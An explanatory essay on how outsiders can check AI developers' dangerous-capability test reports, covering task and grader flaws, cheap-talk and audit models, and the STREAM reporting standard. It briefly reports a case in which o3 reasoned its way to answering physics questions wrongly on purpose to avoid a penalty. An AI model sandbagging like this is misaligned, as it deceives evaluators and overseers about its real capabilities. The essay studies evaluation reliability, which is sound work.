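# How far outsiders can check AI developers' published test results

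## What is there to check in an AI developer's test report?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies that develop the most capable models run these tests around the time of release and publish part of what they find alongside the model in a model report, which many of them call a model card or system card. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers need these tests to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, and that policymakers need to know this too, before anyone can decide responsibly about training, release or security. By the time McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, many leading companies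 had committed to running them regularly.

Most readers of a model report are outsiders. They may be academics, journalists or a rival's customers, but they don't work for the developer or see its confidential information. How much they can check depends on what the developer chooses to publish.

Model reports began as records of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group based mostly at Google, proposed that developers attach such a record, called a model card, to every model they release. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had little documentation that could have warned them. Each card would give the model's version, metrics, decision thresholds and evaluation data, with separate results for different groups of people. Because the developer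 fills in the card, anyone else would need another way to check that the entries are true.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to turn out to be false and open to evidence for or against them. They pointed out that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws and institutions around it, much more than because of its advertising. Claims about AI were often too vague to assess from public information, and the group feared that companies unable to verify each other's claims would race to cut corners. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that public information still rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The same month, the US standards institute NIST wrote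 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge".

### The anatomy of a test result

In an invented example, a developer gives a new model 200 hacking tasks, and the model solves 120 of them, or 60%. The developer counts 65% as dangerous, so it describes the model in its report as "below the threshold". If the model had solved ten more tasks, it would have reached the threshold.

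The conclusion of a test report is the last step in a chain that starts with a threat and continues through a task set, a model checkpoint, elicitation and a scaffold, a grader, a total score and a threshold. A mistake or a lie can enter at any step.

The threat is the harm that the developer worries about. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow a model's release, and fears that the model could help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the official worries only about people who already work at the target. Skill at scouting it from outside then hardly matters, because insiders already know the place. They do need skill at lateral movement, which is getting from one machine on a network to more important ones. But if the likely attacker is a stranger, a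 test of lateral movement alone leaves out scouting, which the attacker also needs, so the 60% is accurate but doesn't show how much the model would help that attacker.

The next thing to check is the tasks. A typical hacking task hides a piece of text behind a security flaw, and the model passes if it submits the text. Gekker and colleagues show how hard it is to design even this kind of task well. The model may recall the solution if the task was in its training data, or find somebody else's account of the flaw if it can search the web. Cutting off web access prevents the search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet.

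*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) catalogues plainer defects, including wrong reference answers, instructions that contradict themselves, and test machines that lack necessary software. Suppose that 16 of the 200 tasks in the invented example were impossible for anyone. The model then solved 120 of the 184 possible tasks, or 65.2%, which is over the threshold.

Even the format of the questions can affect how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI's report on its model o3 gave it 59% on a virology test, the same score as the earlier o1. The models only had to pick one right answer from a list. When the test's makers had both models pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

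A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. Training produces many of them, and the one a developer tests may not be the one it sells. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, conceded in an interview that the published results for the company's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. A company wants high scores on ordinary benchmarks like these, but it has reason to want a low score on a danger test, so it might be tempted to test a weaker or more heavily guarded version. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The two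 would presumably score very differently on the same 200 hacking tasks because of the safeguards alone.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through better prompts, more attempts, tools or further training. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and lets it work in steps. Too little elicitation makes the score too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of this. Adding a missing tool frequently raised performance by more than 10%, and scores on cybersecurity tasks kept rising as testers let the models produce many times more text. A model may also give worse answers than it could. In one case from the paper, o3 concluded in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a score would bring a penalty.

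Scores can also come out too high at this step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which is one of the most common mistakes in elicitation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents under common conditions, found that a scaffold from one test's official repository contained examples from the test itself. The project's team noticed this only when they went through the logs after finishing the evaluation.

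The grader decides whether an attempt counts as solved. It may be a person, a short program or another AI model with a scoring guide. A program can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by searching for the word "Paris", which would pass "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

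Real graders tend to fail less visibly. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a result on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline customer service. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a certain way. About half of the general agent's conversations ended differently, and the software recorded them as failures. When Liu graded those conversations by the test's own rule, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database alone. But in 23 of the supposed failures, the agent had made the database change the task required, so it had solved those tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a review of ten widely used tests, found that flaws in tasks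 and grading misstated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

The total score depends on how repeated attempts are counted and on luck in the choice of tasks. Suppose the model solves a task on one attempt in five. In an average over attempts, that task is worth 0.2. If one success in ten attempts earns full credit, the model has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance of getting it, or about 89%. If the 200 tasks represent a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error of the 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 53% to 67%, which includes the danger threshold.

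People also make mistakes when they write up results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 opens with a list of corrections. A chart for ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, had shown scores on the wrong set of questions, and the text had misstated which of the public questions the model had trained on.

Readers can also check why the threshold is 65%. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the number during test design, because a dispute at the end is far more damaging. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the 60% result can always choose a higher one. The threshold should also be tied to a real-world measure, such as the score of human experts. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six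 tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although on one test the experts had faced a harder version.

The conclusion of a test report is the developer's judgment of what the measurements mean. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call a score descriptive and a verdict such as "safe enough" normative. Some verdicts aren't based on any single number. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. No formula converts that uncertainty into a rating of "low", and another careful reader of the same incidents might have chosen a different rating.

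### What a developer can publish

For the 200-task test, a developer could disclose four kinds of thing.

| Kind of disclosure | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The words "below the threshold", without the evidence |
| Method | What the tasks ask for; the checkpoint, prompts, tools and number of attempts; how the grader works; the 65% threshold and the reason for it |
| Raw results | A list of all 200 tasks with the score on each, and the transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did |
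| Model access | A way for the reader to run the model, ideally the same checkpoint that took the test |

Raw results show which tasks the model solved, so the total of 120 out of 200 does not count. Developers usually print that total beside the method. They can also share the method, raw results or model access only in part. A developer may describe the tasks but not the prompts, or release ten transcripts it chose. Model access ranges from seeing only the model's outputs to holding its weights, the numbers that training produced.

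An outsider can have the item in one row of the table without having those in the rows above it. Anyone with an account can question a commercial chatbot without knowing how its developer tested it. A customer of Claude Fable 5 can use the model, but not in the configuration without safeguards. Liu, by contrast, had the records of thousands of conversations and found the grading error without running any model.

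### Four questions about the same number

An outsider who doubts the phrase "below the threshold" may be doubting several different things.

1. Did the developer run the test as the report describes it?
2. Does the score follow from the results?
3. Does a rerun agree?
4. Does the test support the verdict on risk?

The answers can differ. A developer might say it made ten attempts at each task when it allowed only one. The sum of 120 would then be correct, but the description would be false. Volkswagen, one of the precedents that McCaslin and colleagues cite from other industries, deliberately manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. A developer might also have followed the description exactly but used a grader that recorded unfinished runs as failures.

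Recalculation checks whether the score follows from the results. Someone derives the score again from the developer's own raw results, without running the model. Replication means rerunning the test on the model and comparing the outcomes. Scientists have long made this distinction, though the words vary. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a committee requested by the US Congress used "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. The committee expected near-exact agreement in the first case. It was less strict about the second, where a mismatch can have many causes, some of them harmless.

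Likewise, a recalculation for the 200 tasks should give 120, and if it gives 131, somebody has made a mistake or been dishonest. A replication might give 114 or 127 with nobody at fault, because a model's answers vary from run to run, even at settings meant to remove the randomness.

Agreement on all of this does not settle the verdict. Kirgis and colleagues describe two inferences, one from the score to what the model can do and another from there to what would happen in the world. Either can be wrong even when the score is calculated correctly. The 200 tasks may test memory when the threat depends on finding new flaws. The grader may have the same fault as the one that looked for "Paris", in which case every rerun will produce the same wrong score.

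## How much does a conclusion tell readers when nobody can check it?

Suppose a developer publishes only the words "below the threshold". Readers still learn something if developers of dangerous models are less likely to publish those words than developers of safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much readers learn.

### From a verdict to a probability

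Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 200 are dangerous. A reader who knows nothing else puts the chance that any one model is dangerous at 20%. Assume for now that the tests are perfect. Developers with a safe model always report "below the threshold", and developers with a dangerous one falsely report the same thing with probability m. If m is 0.5, readers see 900 reassuring reports, 800 true and 100 false. The chance that any one of these reports covers a dangerous model is 100/900, or about 11%. For any m, the chance is 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

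If m is 1, the chance of danger stays at the reader's initial estimate of 20%, so the report is uninformative. If m is 0.1, the chance falls to 2.4%.

Real tests also miss some dangerous models, for example because the testers put too little effort into elicitation. If an honest test misses 20% of the 200 dangerous models, 40 of them pass. Then even if no developer lies, 40 of the 840 reassuring reports are wrong, or 4.8%. If developers also lie about half of the 160 dangerous models that the test caught, that adds 80 false reports, so 120 out of 920 are wrong, or 13%.

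| Chance m that a developer lies about a dangerous result | Chance of danger after the report, perfect test | Chance of danger after the report, test that misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When a developer rarely lies, most of the remaining doubt comes from the test. Moving from a perfect test to the weaker one nearly triples the figure at m = 0.1 and hardly changes it at m = 0.5.

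Readers have to estimate m themselves, because the words "below the threshold" contain no information about it. Someone who trusts the company might use 0.1, and a critic might use 0.5. If both think the test is perfect, the first will get 2.4% and the second 11% from the same report, and neither has any evidence to show the other.

A report that a model is dangerous is more convincing than a report that it is safe. In this example, only developers of dangerous models ever report "above the threshold", so that report proves the model is dangerous. In practice, a developer may gain from looking powerful. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, after the model found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".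 If developers of safe models issued false warnings 5% of the time and m were 0.5, there would be 100 true warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning would still raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%.

Ding's paper formally models how such warnings affect a rival laboratory. It assumes that the laboratory giving the warning has verifiable evidence, so the rival accepts that the danger is real and only has to guess how far ahead that laboratory is. A developer who publishes only a conclusion gives readers no such evidence.

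### When messages are free

What determines m for a developer that can publish anything it likes? *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a general version of this problem. A sender knows a fact that a receiver needs in order to act. The sender can send any message at no cost, and the receiver can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

In the standard example, which economists call the uniform-quadratic case, the fact is a model's safety, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest and every value is equally likely. Readers choose how much freedom to allow the model, also from 0 to 1, and they want the freedom to match the safety. The developer wants slightly more freedom than that, by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom allowed and the freedom it wanted.

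Suppose a developer wants readers to think its model is safer than it is by b = 0.05. If readers believed exact numbers, a developer whose model had a safety of 0.60 would report 0.65. Readers would learn to subtract 0.05, the developer would then add 0.10, and so on, until the numbers meant nothing.

Developers can still have reason to report rough categories truthfully, because claiming the next category up would lead readers to choose a higher number than the developer wants. With b = 0.05, there can be three categories, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. Readers who get the middle message know only that the model's safety lies between those boundaries, so they choose the midpoint, 0.30. After the top message, they choose 0.73. A developer whose model is at 0.40 wants readers to choose 0.45. The middle message leaves them 0.15 below that and the top message would put them 0.28 above it,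 so the developer sends the true, middle message. A developer whose model is exactly at the 0.467 boundary would find the two messages equally attractive.

The largest number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. For b = 0.05 the limit is three, because the expression is 0.6 when N is 3 and 1.2 when N is 4. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives that each category is wider than the one below it by 4b, so the three widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The top message, "very safe", therefore covers more than half the scale, including a model at 0.47. At b = 0.10 only two messages remain, and the upper one covers 70% of the scale. At b = 0.25 or more, the developer can convey nothing.

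Bare conclusions can tell readers more than it may seem. By Jain and Roy's formula, a choice of three messages at b = 0.05 cuts readers' average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016, or by about 81%. A developer whose interests are close to the public's could therefore convey most of the useful information by choosing among three vague phrases.

Even then, a conclusion might tell readers nothing. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) notes that another outcome, known as babbling, is always possible. Readers ignore every message, and the developer knows this, so it has no reason to choose its words carefully.

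A bigger problem is that b may not describe developers at all. In the example, a developer with a model at 0.40 would be unhappy if readers treated it as 0.73. That makes sense for a company that fears an accident with its own product. But if every developer wants as much freedom as it can get, whatever its model is like, they all send the top message and m is 1. Sobel concludes that cheap talk about quality can't work, since a seller of bad goods wants the buyer's confidence just as much as a seller of good ones does. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* proves that when all senders want the same reaction, any finite number of rounds of cheap talk gives the receiver no information, so a developer adds nothing to its verdict by repeating it in interviews and blog posts.

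Most developers are probably somewhere in between, and their position can change. Jain and Roy's main example is a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. She gains from running a larger division, especially when demand is strong, so her account of local conditions becomes less credible when the market looks good. By the same logic, readers should give less weight to a conclusion of "below the threshold" when a valuable launch depends on it.

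People also dislike lying, which the basic theory leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats a sender who cannot lie and a sender who lies freely as the two ends of a continuum. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most subjects showed a limited aversion to lying. Telling people about an expert's incentives could improve communication, but it did not guarantee unbiased advice. The weaker the aversion to lying, the less it protects readers. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) shows that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the outcome comes close to pure cheap talk. An employee's discomfort with lying may have little effect when a major release would bring in a lot of revenue.

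### What a chance of detection changes

Readers can deter lying without checking every statement. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that knows what its project earned and an investor who can find out only if someone pays for an audit. If a fixed rule decides when to audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, where the firm pays a set amount and nobody examines its books unless it says it can't pay. Audits therefore check only the claim that would save the firm money. Townsend also shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule.

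For danger tests, developers profit from reporting that a model is "below the threshold". This claim appears in 900 of the 1,000 reports in the first example, so a checker with a small budget would have to pick some of them at random.

A developer benefits from misreporting only if the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the loss from exposure. If a false report gains the developer 10 and exposure loses it 50, the probability of detection must exceed 20% to deter the lie. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a version in which a liar who gets caught also forfeits the gain. The probability must then exceed 10/60, or 16.7%, if a false report takes as much effort to write as a true one.

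To catch a lie in a report, a checker has to examine the report and then notice the lie. A checker who examines 30% of reports and spots 60% of the lies in them detects only 18% of lies, so a developer who gains 10 by lying and loses 50 if caught still benefits on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an audit of a company with 20 internal controls. The auditor inspects eight and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, which gives a 32% chance of catching any particular fault. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 69%. AI developers may replace a model before the second audit, so readers of a model report can't count on later audits.

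Developers also differ in how much they stand to gain. Suppose the gains of those with dangerous models are spread evenly between 0 and 40, and each would lose 50 if exposed. A 20% chance of detection deters only those who would gain less than 10, so m is 0.75. With a perfect test, a reassuring report then lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 16%. A 40% chance of detection lowers m to 0.5. The chance of detection has to reach 72% to lower m to 0.1 and the chance of danger to 2.4%.

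*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) examines how few checks can keep reports honest. Its example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them in class. In the best scheme, the teacher gives everyone at least a minimum grade g and never retests a student who claims g or less. A student who claims a higher score r is retested with probability (r − g) / (r + x), which rises with r. Here −x is the lowest grade a cheat can receive. With g = 0.3, a student who claims 0.9 must face a 67% chance of a retest if that lowest grade is 0, but only 32% if it is −1. For a claim of 0.5, the chances are 40% and 13% respectively.

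If developers are like these students, the strongest claims of safety need the most checking, and heavier penalties reduce the number of checks needed. However, the formula assumes a retest reveals the student's true score exactly. Meir and colleagues find that the problem is much harder when retests are noisy, as tests of AI models are.

Huge penalties may not be a workable substitute for frequent checking. Meir and colleagues limit punishment because excessive penalties may not be allowed. Larger penalties can also lead inspectors to check less, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". Suppose a check costs an inspector 1 and exposing a lie is worth 5 to them. The inspector will check only if at least 20% of reports are lies, so in theory the rate of lying settles at 20%, whatever the penalty. Doubling a caught liar's loss from 50 to 100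 would halve the checking needed to discourage lying, and the inspector would check half as often. In laboratory experiments, higher punishments did reduce inspection, although offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

All of this assumes that there is something to inspect. If a developer publishes only its conclusion, outsiders have no method to question and no results to recalculate, so they would need some other way to detect a problem.

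### Reputation, law, leaks and repeat business

The reason to take a bare conclusion seriously is that a lie could still badly hurt the developer. Customers and governments might stop trusting it, a court might punish it, or an employee might tell a journalist. These pressures probably keep m well below 1 at most large companies. How far below depends on how likely the truth is to come out.

Concern for its reputation often deters a company from making false claims about a model's ordinary abilities, because customers notice when a model is bad at coding, and research groups such as Epoch AI rerun public benchmarks and compare the scores. A false verdict about a hidden danger may not hurt the company's reputation until someone uses the model in an attack, investigators trace the attack to the model, and somebody shows that the developer knew. If that happens to 1% of false verdicts, the loss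 must be 100 times the gain to deter the company. A company can't lose more than it has, so if the gain is large enough, no possible loss will deter it.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to a formal model of users, developers and regulators, because an earlier model didn't specify how users would find out what developers and regulators had done. But press coverage alone doesn't make a conclusion checkable, since a journalist who has only the published conclusion can't check it any better than other readers can.

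Concern for reputation can also discourage honesty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that people who fear legal or reputational consequences may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. Participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who disclose such information. If admitting to a dangerous result does a developer more harm, the gain from hiding it might rise from 10 to 20, and the chance of detection needed to deter a lie would double to 40%. Even *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a fuller model card, acknowledges that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably, and recommends outside audits among other remedies.

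Legal liability has a great advantage over reputation because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. Some laws now ban developers from making false statements about risk. But a ban does little unless somebody enforces it, and the record of enforcing food label rules in the United States is discouraging. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, report that when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped testing random samples, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

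Companies sometimes challenge a rival's claims in court, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over its advertising of a pomegranate drink. A rival AI developer has the expertise to question a safety verdict but, like the public, can't see the confidential tests. Penalties may also be small. Shen and colleagues expect California to enforce its law on training-data disclosures through a general statute with civil penalties of at most $2,500 per violation.

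Vague wording also protects developers from liability, so liability is weakest for the statements that readers are least able to check. If a company reports 60% on a named set of tasks and its records show 70%, the statement is false. But if it reports only that a model is "below the threshold of concern" and has never published the threshold, a lawyer would struggle to find a fact that contradicts it.

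Leaks are perhaps the best of these substitutes, because employees may know what the tests found. Suppose ten people know that a verdict is false and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which is enough to deter a lie with a gain of 10 and a loss of 50. If each has only a 2% chance, the total is 18%, which isn't enough. Real employees' decisions aren't independent, because confidentiality agreements and shares in the company give all of them reasons to stay quiet. Yann LeCun was already leaving Meta when he spoke about the Llama 4 results.

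A developer that deals with the same users repeatedly has a reason to protect its future sales. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can pay to check what such a developer did, and defines trust as checking less often. In an illustration using the paper's payoffs, each round of use is worth 10 to the developer, safety costs 2, the penalty for an unsafe product is 1, and there are ten rounds. If users always adopt the product without checking, an unsafe developer earns 9 a round and a safe one earns 8. If users check every time and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer averages 0.9 a round over the ten rounds, while the safe one still earns 8.

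Bashir and colleagues find that, over the long run, systems become both safe and widely used only when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still check at least occasionally. Blind trust lets unsafe products spread. The researchers also assume that a user who checks learns the truth. But someone can use a chatbot every day for a year without learning whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

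Even where these pressures work well, they mainly deter lies. A developer that sincerely runs a weak test has published no false statement, and its employees have no secret to leak. The threat of punishment may even make weak tests more attractive, because a weak test can produce the same reassuring words as a lie with less legal risk. Suppose no developer ever lies but the test misses 60% of dangerous models. Then 120 of 920 reassuring reports are wrong, or 13%, the same share as when developers lie about half of their dangerous results and the test misses 20%. A reader who sees only "below the threshold" can't tell these two situations apart.

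## What can outsiders check once the method is published?

A published method lets readers judge whether a test could support its conclusion. Ho and Berg (2025) did this for the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In one test, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score, which would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no result could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the test had this flaw. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for the model anyway, because it couldn't rule out the danger.

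Ho and Berg also had doubts about ProtocolQA, a public test that several companies use. Its makers put errors into published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it's unclear what a high score means for the threat.

Neither criticism required access to a model. But Ho and Berg could not check the scores, and wrote that they could do little more than "take what the labs say on trust".

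### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a list of the details readers need for this kind of criticism. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, so it can be tried on the invented test from earlier, in which a model solved 120 of 200 hacking tasks and the danger threshold was 65%.

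| Category and number of criteria | What the developer would report about the 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | Which attackers it worries about; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the skill; a sample task and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Whether the 200 tasks are the full set; what counts as a solution; who checked the tasks and the grader |
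| Elicitation (3) | Which checkpoint it tested; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools, attempts and time limits |
| Model performance (3) | The average or best score, the margin of error and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance (5) | How well human hackers did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
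| Interpretation (5) | How the 60% led to the verdict; what would have changed the verdict; how scores might soon rise; how long staff had to study the results; who disagreed |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For the threshold, the developer must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the skill. To get the full point, it must also give the 65% figure, explain it, and say whether the figure was chosen before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion.

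With these details, a reader could challenge a "below the threshold" result without running the model. For instance, if the developer discloses that nobody checked whether the tasks were solvable, the reader knows that a few impossible tasks could have kept the score under the threshold.

Or suppose the developer discloses that the model had one attempt at each task. A real attacker could try again. If the model had even a 2% chance of solving each failed task on a new attempt, it would solve about 15 of the 80 with ten more attempts at each, and its score would rise to about 67%. The reader doesn't know whether 2% is right, but can see that a score this close to the threshold, from one attempt per task, is weak evidence that the model would stay below the threshold with more attempts.

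The human baseline matters just as much. If the 65% is the average score of five of the world's best hackers, a model could score lower and still be better at hacking than most criminals. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that if the human participants had too little time or no reason to try hard, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave them out of the public report without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides an attestation. Readers then have to trust that body instead of the developer on those points.

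### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the chemical and biological sections of three reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so none wrote with its criteria in mind.

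For most of the tests, two analysts graded every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. For lack of time, only one analyst first assessed the Gemini report. All three graders then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. They sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. All three had also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

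Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, and the comparison used a total of 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight of the 16, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven even partly.

Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so each report on its own did worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also left out different things. On a virology test that all three used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two did the reverse.

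Three of the seven unmet criteria matter a great deal for judging a verdict. No company gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Without the elicitation details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort to draw out its abilities. They also can't rule out that a company would have called its model safe whatever the scores were, if it never said which results would have changed its conclusion.

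Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 shows why sample questions matter. One of its private tests had 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". From that number, a reader can calculate that a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. But Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed protocol. They suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, which OpenAI had done in earlier research.

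### When two models tie

The virology test is the clearest example of a method changing what a score means. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses.

Reed and colleagues reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer. In the harder format that SecureBio recommends, where they had to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

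A simplified version of the test shows how the format can hide a difference. Suppose each question lists five statements. If only one is right and the model has to pick it, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any number of them may be right, there are 32 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. In the second format, the model has to judge all five statements correctly, so a four-point difference in accuracy per statement can become a nine-point difference in the score. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets the whole question right 44% of the time (0.85⁵), while one that judges each correctly 81% of the time gets it right 35% of the time.

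OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format. A careful reader could have worked out that this made guessing easier, and might have suspected that the test was too easy to separate the two models, which tied at 59%. But two equally skilled models would also have tied. A reader could not have told which explanation was right from any description of the method. Somebody had to run both models in the harder format, where they scored 44% and 35%.

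SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of ignoring the test makers' advice. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The o3 report clearly explains how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Ho and Berg quote the test makers' finding that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The experts took the harder format, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44% in that format, which is twice their score. Comparing their score with o3's 59% would exaggerate the model's lead. Both of o3's scores are higher than the experts' average, so its high level of skill was visible even though the choice of format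 hid its progress since o1.

### Scores without a human baseline

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report compared the model only with other Gemini models. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors on every test, but readers couldn't tell whether any of these models was closer to a student or to a professor. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect when developers rely on such comparisons, in which each model looks only a little better than the last while the whole series may be approaching a dangerous level.

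Outsiders could fill this gap because the tests were public and other publications had already reported expert scores, which Reed and colleagues used. They couldn't have done the same for Anthropic's 33 private questions. Under STREAM, a developer gets no credit for a baseline that appears only in another publication. An official deciding about a release may not know that the other publication exists, though the rule may seem pedantic to a specialist who knows where to look.

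### Reporting in 2026

McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and planned to revise it. Reed and colleagues urged others to grade newer reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, doesn't use STREAM, but it describes how recent model reports handle several of the points STREAM covers.

Outsiders can check whether a company tested the model it released. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the final round of tests used the released version. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round and described the changes. Anthropic also tested versions of Opus 4.7 without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

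Some published human baselines are now quite detailed. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD experts on its 108-question, open-ended version of ProtocolQA. On another test of laboratory troubleshooting, it used 12 PhD experts and reported their 80th-percentile score, which was 36.4%. Only two or three of the 12 scored above that point, so a different group of 12 might have produced a very different figure. Outsiders can notice this weakness only because OpenAI published the number of experts along with the score.

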